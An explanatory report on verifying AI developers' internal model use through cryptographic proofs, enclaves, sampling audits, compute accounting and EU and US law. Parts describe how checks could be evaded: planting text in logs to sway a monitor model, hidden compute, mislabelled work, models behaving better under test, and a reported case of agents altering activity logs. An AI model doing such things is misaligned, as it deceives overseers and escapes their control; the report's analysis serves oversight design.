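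Publishing every answer could make the model easier to distill, so South and colleagues suggest a further proof that reveals only the final score. This protects the developer better but gives the auditor less to examine. For example, a facial recognition system could have high overall accuracy but work much better on white and male faces, and an auditor who saw only the overall score would miss this. South and colleagues' proofs also reveal the model's general architecture.

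South and colleagues included small language models among their examples, with a separate proof for each token. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) measured proof times for simpler models used for credit scoring, income prediction and image recognition. Generating a proof took 0.4–0.6 seconds for the smallest model (110 weights), depending on the software, and 7.8 seconds for the largest (3.5 million weights). Checking a proof for the small models took 0.15–0.33 seconds.

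For the 110-weight model, making a proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. The enclave experiments that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite took 1.05–2.13 times as long as running a model normally, though they used different models and hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit occasional audits where the evidence can't depend on trusting a chip maker, and that enclaves or sampling are better for a constant stream of requests.

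### How large a model can be

Newer systems have greatly reduced the computation needed for proofs about language models. The largest model with full proofs by late 2026 appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 401 billion weights. However, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, and some DeepSeek models are larger than Maverick, so Maverick may not be the largest.

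The Maverick proofs came from FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside cryptographers announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic suggests such proofs could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM, a system from 2024, and with Solberg's system, Sable.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
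|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 23 milliseconds each | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 9 milliseconds per token | Yes |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others come from Solberg. FlashProve's speed is an average for batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes on one H100 GPU. It is this fast partly because Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

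Proving time also depends on hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from the largest version of GPT-2 it tested took 526 seconds on ordinary processors.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve still has an overhead of 70–95 times compared with running the model. At 111 tokens per second, one GPU would take about 62 hours to prove the answers to a test of 24,000 prompts, if each answer were 1,024 tokens long. A developer could easily spare that GPU time for an occasional audit. But if its staff and agents processed a trillion tokens a day, proving all of them would take more than 100,000 GPUs.

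Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how many times larger those models are than Maverick. The difference in text length is clearer, since FlashProve's measurements cover 1,024 tokens and an agent working on a long task may process hundreds of thousands. Solberg found that at 16,384 tokens, about half the proving work came from attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other. Attention work grows with the square of the length and the rest grows in proportion to it, so a text ten times as long would need about 55 times as much work.

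By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one output token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices in sampling and the stopping rule.

#### The proved model and the running model

Both systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds during the calculations. The order of the calculations can therefore change the result slightly, and a small change can alter the next token and everything after it.

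According to Solberg, the most likely next token in FlashProve's whole-number model differed from the original's in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the figure was 13.7%. If an overseer asked for proof of an answer that an employee received last week, an honest developer might therefore be unable to provide it. The developer could avoid this by having staff use the whole-number version, but that version may be less accurate.

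### Computing on data that stays secret

The developer usually sees the test questions when it makes a zero-knowledge proof, because it has to run the model on them. Two other cryptographic methods could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, as the enclave did in the Gemini pilot.

In fully homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer without decrypting them. Every multiplication becomes a much larger calculation on long encrypted values. In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of every secret number. Each computer can add its shares on its own, but the computers have to exchange messages to multiply, and a large model needs billions of multiplications for each token.

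*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both methods add significant overhead, and that much of the overhead in multi-party computation comes from communication. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a multi-party computation system that took 22 seconds to produce one token from a 7-billion-weight Llama model. Multi-party computation protects the secrets only if the computers' owners do not secretly combine their shares.

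### Checking samples

An auditor can reduce the computation required by checking only a random sample of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), introduced AFTUNE, a system that does this for fine-tuning and ordinary use. It was designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they cannot see.

AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their fingerprints. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave on the company's premises recomputes them and compares the results with the saved numbers. Each block is small enough to run in an ordinary processor's enclave, so the company can train the model on its usual GPUs.

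On models with 8 and 14 billion weights, keeping these records made training 11–36% slower and ordinary use 4–15% slower. Repeating one block of training in the enclave took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. The records take up 131–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

The chance of catching a dishonest company depends on how many blocks it changed:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − share of blocks checked)^(number of blocks changed)

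If a company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the chance of detection is about 65%. If it tampers with only one block, the chance falls to 1%. Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for several kinds of cheating on the 8-billion-weight model:

| What the company does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
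| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Changes a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Sampling therefore works well against a company that saves money by skipping work, but less well against one that makes a small, deliberate change such as planting a hidden trigger. The company also has to send the fingerprints before it learns which blocks the customer will check. Otherwise it could compute those blocks correctly and cheat on the rest.

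The enclave's results never match the GPU's exactly, so AFTUNE has to allow small differences. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, rounding errors in ordinary use were large enough to hide malicious changes to the activations, so they recommend a more precise format. AFTUNE reduces the work of checking, but it still relies on the enclave, so auditors have to trust the chip maker.

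*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer runs its normal floating-point model and commits to a record of the calculations, then proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within the expected rounding error. With the default settings, the developer could skip just under half of the computation without detection. Lowering this limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. So far, Song has produced complete proofs only for small models, including one with 0.6 billion weights.

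Some methods that need less computation give up part of the secrecy. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks random paths through the network and produces a proof in milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

Researchers have also developed proofs about training. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof covering 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, proving a training run of 10 trillion tokens one piece at a time would take about 80,000 years, so an overseer could only check samples.

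### What a proof settles

A valid proof gives an overseer strong evidence that one committed model produced a set of results. Two proofs with the same commitment can link a test score from March and an answer from June to the same model, even if the developer owns every machine involved. Anyone can check the proofs years later without the developer's help. The verifier still has to trust the cryptography and the checking software. Solberg reports that FlashProve's designers verified its protocol with the proof checker Lean, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

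The proof does not show whether the test was any good. A developer could train a model on the test questions and then prove a perfect score. It could also test 20 models in private and publish a proof for only the best one. An auditor can prevent the first by choosing new questions after the developer has published its commitment, and the second by requiring a commitment for every model before testing starts. Neither measure would help if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual.

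A proof, like an enclave's attestation, doesn't guarantee that staff are using the model it identifies. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it to Volkswagen's use of software that behaved differently during emissions tests. Each new version of a model also needs a new commitment and new proofs of its test scores.

Proponents reply that a developer who makes commitments early and often will find it much harder to substitute one model for another. South and colleagues propose that auditors challenge the developer at random to prove that the committed model gave a particular answer. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest linking every input and output in a chain of fingerprints, so that the developer cannot change old entries unnoticed.

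Suppose a developer commits to each new model before staff can use it, and every night commits to that day's record of prompts and answers. If 5% of the recorded answers came from a different model, an overseer who challenged 59 of them at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that did. At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 59 records of 1,024 tokens would take one GPU about nine minutes, if staff used the whole-number version of the model. The developer could not wait for an investigation to begin and then present a safer model as the one it had been using.

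But the overseer can challenge only answers that are in the record. If a team runs a second model on other machines and leaves its answers out, the developer can pass every challenge. No proof about the committed model can rule out a second one, so the overseer would still need a separate count of the developer's computing power.

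## Repeated checks on how models are used inside a company

A visiting auditor sees a company's records only as they stand during the visit, and staff may give an agent new permissions a week later. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) proposes an automatic check that runs between visits. An open model in an enclave reads the company's private logs, answers a question both sides agreed on, and sends out only the answer.

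A person who read the same logs would remember them, but the enclave can erase everything when it finishes. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, had already argued that a capable model could act as a trusted third party where cryptography is not yet practical. The model would have to keep no memory between sessions, and strict rules would have to govern its inputs, its outputs and where information flows. Cryptography is not yet practical for many questions about internal use, because a question like "did someone approve this?" is hard to write as the equations that a zero-knowledge proof needs.

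In Rinberg's design, the two sides first write a plan that lists every step. Each step is either a short piece of code or a question to a named open model, which both sides can examine beforehand. Both sign the plan, and neither can change it without the other's signature.

### One question, asked every week

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any unreleased model started a training run that week without a person's approval. The check might work as follows:

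1. During a visit, the auditor finds out where the company records its training runs and how staff approve them. The two sides agree on definitions. They might count any training job of more than 1,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour is one chip-hour), and accept an approval only if a named employee gave it before the job started.
2. Both sides sign the plan and check the enclave's attestation.
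3. At the end of each week, the company encrypts its job records, approval messages and list of unreleased models so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them in.
4. Code in the enclave picks out the large training runs that unreleased models started. Say there are 60.
5. The open model reads the messages about each run and decides whether anyone approved it. Code could check for a ticked box, but a model has to judge whether "fine by me once the data is fixed" was an approval.
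6. A last piece of code checks that the result is either "yes" or "no" and releases it.

The last step is ordinary code, so the answer can carry at most one bit even if the model misbehaves. At one bit a week, the overseer receives 52 bits a year, which is less than seven letters of ordinary text. But a single bit can reveal a trade secret, such as whether the company uses a particular training method. The company can protect that secret only by refusing to sign a plan that includes that question.

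One bit may also give the overseer too little information. If the model wrongly flags 1% of properly approved runs, the chance of at least one false flag among 60 runs is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. A company that had approved every run would still fail the check almost every other week. A count of flagged runs, from 0 to 60, would take six bits and let the overseer distinguish a week with one flagged run from a week with thirty.

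### Disputed flags

Rinberg handles false flags by letting the company appeal. If a flag is wrong, some fact must show this, and the company is most likely to have it. Within a fixed time, the company can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelt job name that had hidden an approval, and run the check again. Or it can propose a second question, such as whether the flagged job was a routine test that the plan excludes. The enclave evaluates both kinds of appeal, so the auditor never sees the underlying records.

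A public ledger lists every appeal, with a few words about each one that succeeded. If a company tried twenty slightly different corrections until one passed, the ledger would show the rejections. Rinberg argues that because honest companies can clear themselves, the two sides can use a sensitive check that raises too many flags rather than too few.

Appeals can correct only mistaken flags. When the model misses an unapproved run, the company has no reason to appeal and the overseer does not know there is anything to dispute. A correction is also only as reliable as the company's claim that the original record was wrong.

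### Logs written to mislead the model

Someone could put text in the logs that makes the model more likely to answer "no". Because the model is open, a dishonest company could test wording on its own copy until it found some that worked. The agents under examination could also add such text, since they write many of the messages in these logs. Some of OpenAI's agents altered activity logs during the July incident.

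Rinberg suggests naming several models in the plan and letting the enclave choose one at random each time, so that the same planted instructions would have to work on all of them. Each side could also screen the model's input for such instructions with its own secret filter. A reader of the proposal suggested using a closed model, which the company could not practise on. But a closed model could leak secrets, for instance by raising a false alarm whenever it detected a certain training method. To guard against this, the reader proposed a majority vote among five models from auditors in five countries.

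*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) relies more on deterrence. It describes a system from the British research agency ARIA that lets an outsider ask a model true-or-false questions about private files. The company fingerprints every file before the questions start, and the company and the enclave both sign a running record of what the model reads. A planted instruction might still work, but the company can't remove it from the record afterwards. The detailed log stays encrypted under the company's key, so an outsider would probably need a court order or a contract to open it.

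Rowstron also tested how reliable the answers were, using 21 published computer science papers and their code. When the system received the wrong paper for each set of code, it correctly said every time that the code did not implement the paper. Three other questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete. Swapping the paper should not have affected those answers, but 18 of 63 changed. The changed answers seemed to be borderline cases, which an overseer who receives one bit a week cannot tell from clear ones. Rowstron suggests reporting probabilities instead of single words.

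Each audit of five questions took about 20 to 85 minutes. The system allows around 40 answers per session, each with four possible values (true, false, unsure or error), so a session can leak at most about 80 bits. But Rowstron only simulated the enclave, and the model was Gemini 3 Pro running on Google's servers, so Google received parts of the code. A smaller model inside the enclave would have kept the code private, but its analysis would have been weaker.

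Rinberg's prototype runs in a real enclave, on Tinfoil's platform. In its main example, a user submits her chat messages and an AI company is allowed to ask only what share of them concern work. Rinberg acknowledges that anyone can sign in as either side and see both sides' data, that a restart may erase the plans, and that nobody with a real reason to break the system has tried. The model may also lack necessary background, such as how a company's software divides chips among teams, and a more capable model would not solve that.

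### Positive and negative commitments

Even a perfect weekly check would cover only the records that reach the enclave. Rinberg distinguishes two things a company might prove. A positive commitment shows that the company's account of what is happening is true, which here means that the agreed check ran on the submitted records and the answer was "no". A negative commitment, or completeness statement, shows that nothing else is happening. The weekly check provides no evidence of this, because a team could start training runs on a second cluster of computers whose records never reach the enclave.

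Rinberg therefore wants human auditors to return periodically. On each visit they would confirm that the check still receives live records from the systems staff actually use, and look for new questions to automate. Rinberg cites the METR tester who worked inside Anthropic as a precedent.

Rinberg thinks this combination provides both commitments, because the auditor has had access to the whole system. That is too optimistic if the company can decline requests, as Anthropic could with METR, or if a team moves its work the day after a visit. If the enclave could query the data centre directly, as the same reader suggested, the company would find it harder to leave out a file, but it would still decide which machines the enclave could reach.

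Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about enclaves in general. The paper came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and gives the author's own views. It divides the task into checking that a company's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Enclaves could help with the first two if their security holds. But a machine's operator can start a second enclave that the audited one cannot see, so the audited enclave cannot show that the declarations are complete.

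A small gap can be serious. If a company hides 1% of the work of 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations per second, the hidden work takes about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems that still have "no settled design".

### Counting chip-hours

Every hidden training run or team of agents needs chips, so an overseer can look for undeclared work by comparing what the chips could have done with what the company says they did. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing power a cloud customer uses. The estimate gives an upper limit on the size of any single job, even if nobody knows what the job was. Later proposals use the term for checking that declared work adds up to the total.

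A company with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available in a week. Suppose it declares the following:

| Work | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Training new models | 6.0 |
| Research experiments | 3.5 |
| Use of models by staff and their agents | 2.0 |
| Use of models by customers | 4.0 |
| **Total declared** | **15.5** |
| **Unexplained** | **1.3** |

The unexplained part is about 8% of the total, equivalent to some 7,700 chips running all week. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, they could have done a great deal:

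1.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

This is about six times the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Some of the chips may only have been broken or waiting for work, which electricity meters on the servers could show. If the meters showed that chips were idle for 0.8 million of these hours, the remaining 0.5 million would still be enough for 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

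#### From inspecting chips to adding up totals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal for how governments could enforce rules on large training runs. A company would prove that it had not done a forbidden run partly by proving which runs it had done. Each chip would save a copy of the weights held in its memory at random moments. The company would keep a record of the training that produced those weights, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that the saved weights matched the record.

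For a run of about 10^25 operations spread over a year, a company would need 314 chips of the type Shavit considered. If it owned 100,000 and each chip involved had a 95% chance of having saved a copy in the past month, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run:

1 − (1 − 0.00314 × 0.95)^770 ≈ 0.90

Catching a training run the size of GPT-3's would take about 24,300 inspections, because it would involve so few of the chips. Shavit thought saved weights could also help an overseer identify which model staff were running in ordinary use. However, the same chips can do unrelated work such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no simple way to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

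*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would issue a receipt for each job. The company would then show that the receipts added up to the full capacity of its data centres and that none of the jobs broke the rules.

#### How much work fits into an hour

The sum is harder than it looks because chips rarely work at full speed. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. One of their methods converts declared operations into chip-hours:

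chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^25 operations on chips with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second. The run takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 5.6 million at 50%. If the overseer assumes 40% and the company achieves 50%, the company can hide 1.4 million chip-hours, which is more than the unexplained amount in the earlier example. If the overseer assumes 50% and the company achieves 40%, an honest company appears to be hiding the same amount.

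Baker and colleagues would have the overseer assume high utilisation, so that a company cannot claim more chip time than it needed, and offer technical help to companies that fall short of that level. Their second method estimates operations from the chips' electricity use. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an honest company that declares 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25, so a third of the measured work seems to be missing from its declaration.

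The third method compares patterns in electricity use with those expected from the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests this idea. The monitor learned to recognize declared work from examples and set an alarm level. It worked when the examples covered every kind of declared work. When one kind was missing altogether, the alarm sounded almost continuously while that work ran. When the missing kind appeared only in the data used to set the alarm level, the level rose so high that the monitor missed hidden work. A company that often invents new kinds of experiment would have to keep updating the examples, and an error in its declarations could make the monitor useless.

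The limit on hidden computing is much tighter when the overseer can repeat some of the declared work, according to other research that the November paper cites. To do this, the overseer needs a trustworthy record of the work's inputs and outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that fingerprints all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that a separate cluster can later replay the declared jobs and compare the results. An agent that launches experiments in the same data centre may send little traffic across that boundary, but further devices inside the data centre could capture some of its internal traffic.

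### Work under the wrong label

A company can also describe the work falsely and still make its totals add up. In the example, it could report one million chip-hours of use by staff and agents as use by customers, and the unexplained amount would still be 1.3 million. Repeating the job could confirm the calculations but would not expose the false description, because the same model does the same calculations whether a customer or a research agent sent the request.

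Electrical measurements are no better at revealing purpose. In the November tests, one of the monitor's scores fell between 0.66 and 0.71 for hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI, so that score could not distinguish them.

Customers usually pay for their use, so an auditor could compare the number of tokens the company billed with the number it says it produced for customers. This check would not cover free services. Some work could also count as either customer or internal use. For example, engineers might test a new model on real customers' requests, or use customers' conversations to train the next one. The overseer and the company would need rules for such cases before the first declaration. Otherwise, each would have reason to choose the category that suited it.

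An auditor in a box could also check the labels. Each week, the enclave could draw 500 random jobs labelled as customer use, read their account details and instructions, and release only the number that seemed to come from staff. If 5% of all jobs labelled as customer use were mislabelled, the sample would contain about 25 of them.

### Chips outside the count

Everything so far assumes that the overseer knows how many chips there are. A company could rent chips from a cloud provider and leave them out of its declaration. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a set of proposals for American export controls, would have providers report each customer's computing twice a year, backed by billing records. The provider would calculate it as follows:

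operations = theoretical operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An overseer would have to combine the reports from every provider, because a company could split its work among several or rent through a subsidiary. Reports that arrive twice a year would also come too late to answer questions about the previous week.

Chips in a secret data centre would not appear in any provider's reports. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory, which is possible because few companies make them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes looking for undeclared data centres in the national grid's electricity records, but does not cover sites that generate their own power. It suggests that grid records, together with meters inside known data centres, could also show whether a declared site was diverting electricity to hidden machines.

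Employees may notice things that are hard to find by counting chips, such as falsely labelled work. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send a varying group of them to a building that the overseer controls. Each employee could speak there in private, and the company would not know who had reported something.

### Measuring how far AI has automated research

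The same records could show how much of a company's research its models do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, including these:

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to training, experiments, internal use and customers | Companies may sort the same work differently | High |
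| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Changes with chip prices | Moderate |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do, and with what human approval | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Undetected attempts are missing | Moderate to high |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on tasks such as coding or reviewing AI's work | Does not measure quality or mental effort | Low to moderate |

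No single measure is enough to show how much of a company's research is done by AI. If a company spends $9 billion of a $12 billion research budget on computing, its capital share is 75%. If chip prices then rise by a third and the company buys the same amount of computing, the share rises to 80% even though AI does no more of the work. Computing records could help to explain such a change. If use by staff and agents doubled from 2 to 4 million chip-hours a week while customers' use rose by only 10%, business growth would be unlikely to explain the doubling.

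The weekly check on approvals would correct the main weakness of permission lists. A list might require agents to get a person's approval before starting a training run, and the check would show whether they did. A detailed breakdown of computing power could also inform the dispute over whether AI or extra computing power explains most of Anthropic's acceleration.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies would collect most of this data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Many of the measures also cover only automation that has already happened. AI could take over nearly every research task without speeding up progress much, as long as people still had to do the one that remained. Automating that task could then speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measures.

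Overseers would also have to decide what level is too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published such figures, but that neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress applies to the overall pace of its research rather than to any of these measures.

### Privacy of staff and customers

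Records detailed enough to show how a company uses its models also contain personal information about employees and customers. Software that measures how researchers spend their time might use AI to classify whatever is on their screens. Logs of internal use contain employees' mistakes, unfinished ideas and private remarks, and customers' conversations may include medical or legal matters. Some business customers have contracts that require the AI company to keep no copy of their conversations, so an auditor can't read them later.

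Rinberg proposes keeping such conversations in encrypted form, with a key that only the enclave holds. The customer and the AI company sign a plan that lists the permitted questions. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, Rinberg and two co-authors explain that the enclave runs only the questions on that list. This would stop a company from turning a search for weapons research into a search for political opinions. But the conversations would still exist, and a flaw in the enclave could expose them. Customers who had paid for deletion would have to accept that risk.

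Employees have less protection under this design because only the company and the auditor sign the plan for an audit of internal use, even though the model reads employees' messages. The company and the auditor could agree to ban questions about named people and release only group totals. Rinberg's prototype requires groups of at least three, which may be too few. For example, reporting that three people on a three-person team skipped the approval step would identify all of them.

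Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive, so companies have their own reason to want only totals released. An enclave could receive the full breakdown of chip-hours each week and report only whether the unexplained share was above 5%. This would let the overseer know when to investigate while revealing almost nothing to competitors about the company's plans.

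## What laws and bills let an overseer demand

METR could read Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed, and the company withdrew one planned check partway through. A law can require developers to allow such checks. But most laws now in force tie an overseer's powers to a model's release and cover internal use only indirectly.

### Europe's power to examine a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the large models behind chatbots. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Its enforcement powers over such models took effect on 2 August 2026, and they work in stages:

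1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists is the typical reason.
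3. The Commission then requests access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has to give its reasons and a deadline, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work.
4. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €40 billion, that would be up to €1.2 billion.

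Article 92 is worded broadly enough to cover most of the technical arrangements described so far. An interface that returns activations and an enclave like the one Pour Demain designed are both technical means of access. The article does not mention weights by name, so a developer could offer either as a safer way to comply. Activity logs and permission settings are records rather than parts of the model, so the Commission would have to request them under Article 91.

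Article 92 gives the Commission no right to enter a developer's offices, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The AI Act leaves the details of evaluations, including how the Commission selects outside experts, to implementing rules. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so there is little practice to judge them by.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the trade secrets and source code a developer hands over. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against attackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The confidentiality duty has exceptions, taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, for cases such as a whistleblower who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

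### Models that never reach the European market

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers who place a model on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI attributed most of the July attack on Hugging Face to a research prototype it did not intend to release, which would probably fall outside the definition.

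The Act's preamble suggests that the duties cover some models used only internally. It says that the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer for the AI Office could argue that a model which writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is essential to that product. A developer would reply that the coding model itself is not on the market. The developer may have the better case, because the preamble helps courts interpret the Act but does not create duties.

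The AI Office has a stronger legal basis when a company uses a model internally and later releases it. Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, also requires a report on each such model. The report must describe how the model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This provides some of the information about use, as reported by the developer.

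The code also requires a developer that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must agree to protect confidential information. These terms are also tied to release, so they don't require an outside test of an internal model unless the company plans to sell it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

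### Voluntary access in the United States

The US government has no comparable statutory power. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the framework works in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Developers may therefore not feel free to refuse access. Even so, a right to access models before release does not cover models that a company never releases.

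In September, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. The vice president presented it as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord at first had no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

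These pledges are voluntary, and the audits have no deadline. In Stan's list of the commitments, the relevant one is only to "hire an external auditor", which does not specify what the auditor may see. A company could meet it by giving an auditor black-box access to a released model, or by letting a team read internal logs for three months.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most capable models, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The main differences are these:

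| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

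The draft SAFE AI Act would do the most to open companies' internal use of models to inspection. Evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally as well as before release. The regulator could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them, and to maintain a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

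Evaluators working inside a company with legal authority would resemble bank supervisors more closely than METR's team at Anthropic did. They could start from the company's own records of which models staff use, and if the company refused a request, it would be breaking the law rather than ending a contract. To apply the limits on growth, they would also need measures of research speed and computing power like those that METR and Anthropic found hard to interpret.

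The draft is at an early stage. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promised civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, evaluators would probably not test internal models until September 2028.

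Congress has moved quickly towards stronger bills. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring government testing of models before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026, a draft bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte included independent audits but would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. In July, Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act, which again included independent audits and uniform national standards. None of the three bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws.

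#### Government evaluators or private ones

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the testing to private organisations that barely exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five leading developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It also warns that a requirement to test before release works only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every model. Keeping up would be harder with internal models, because companies produce many more versions than they release.

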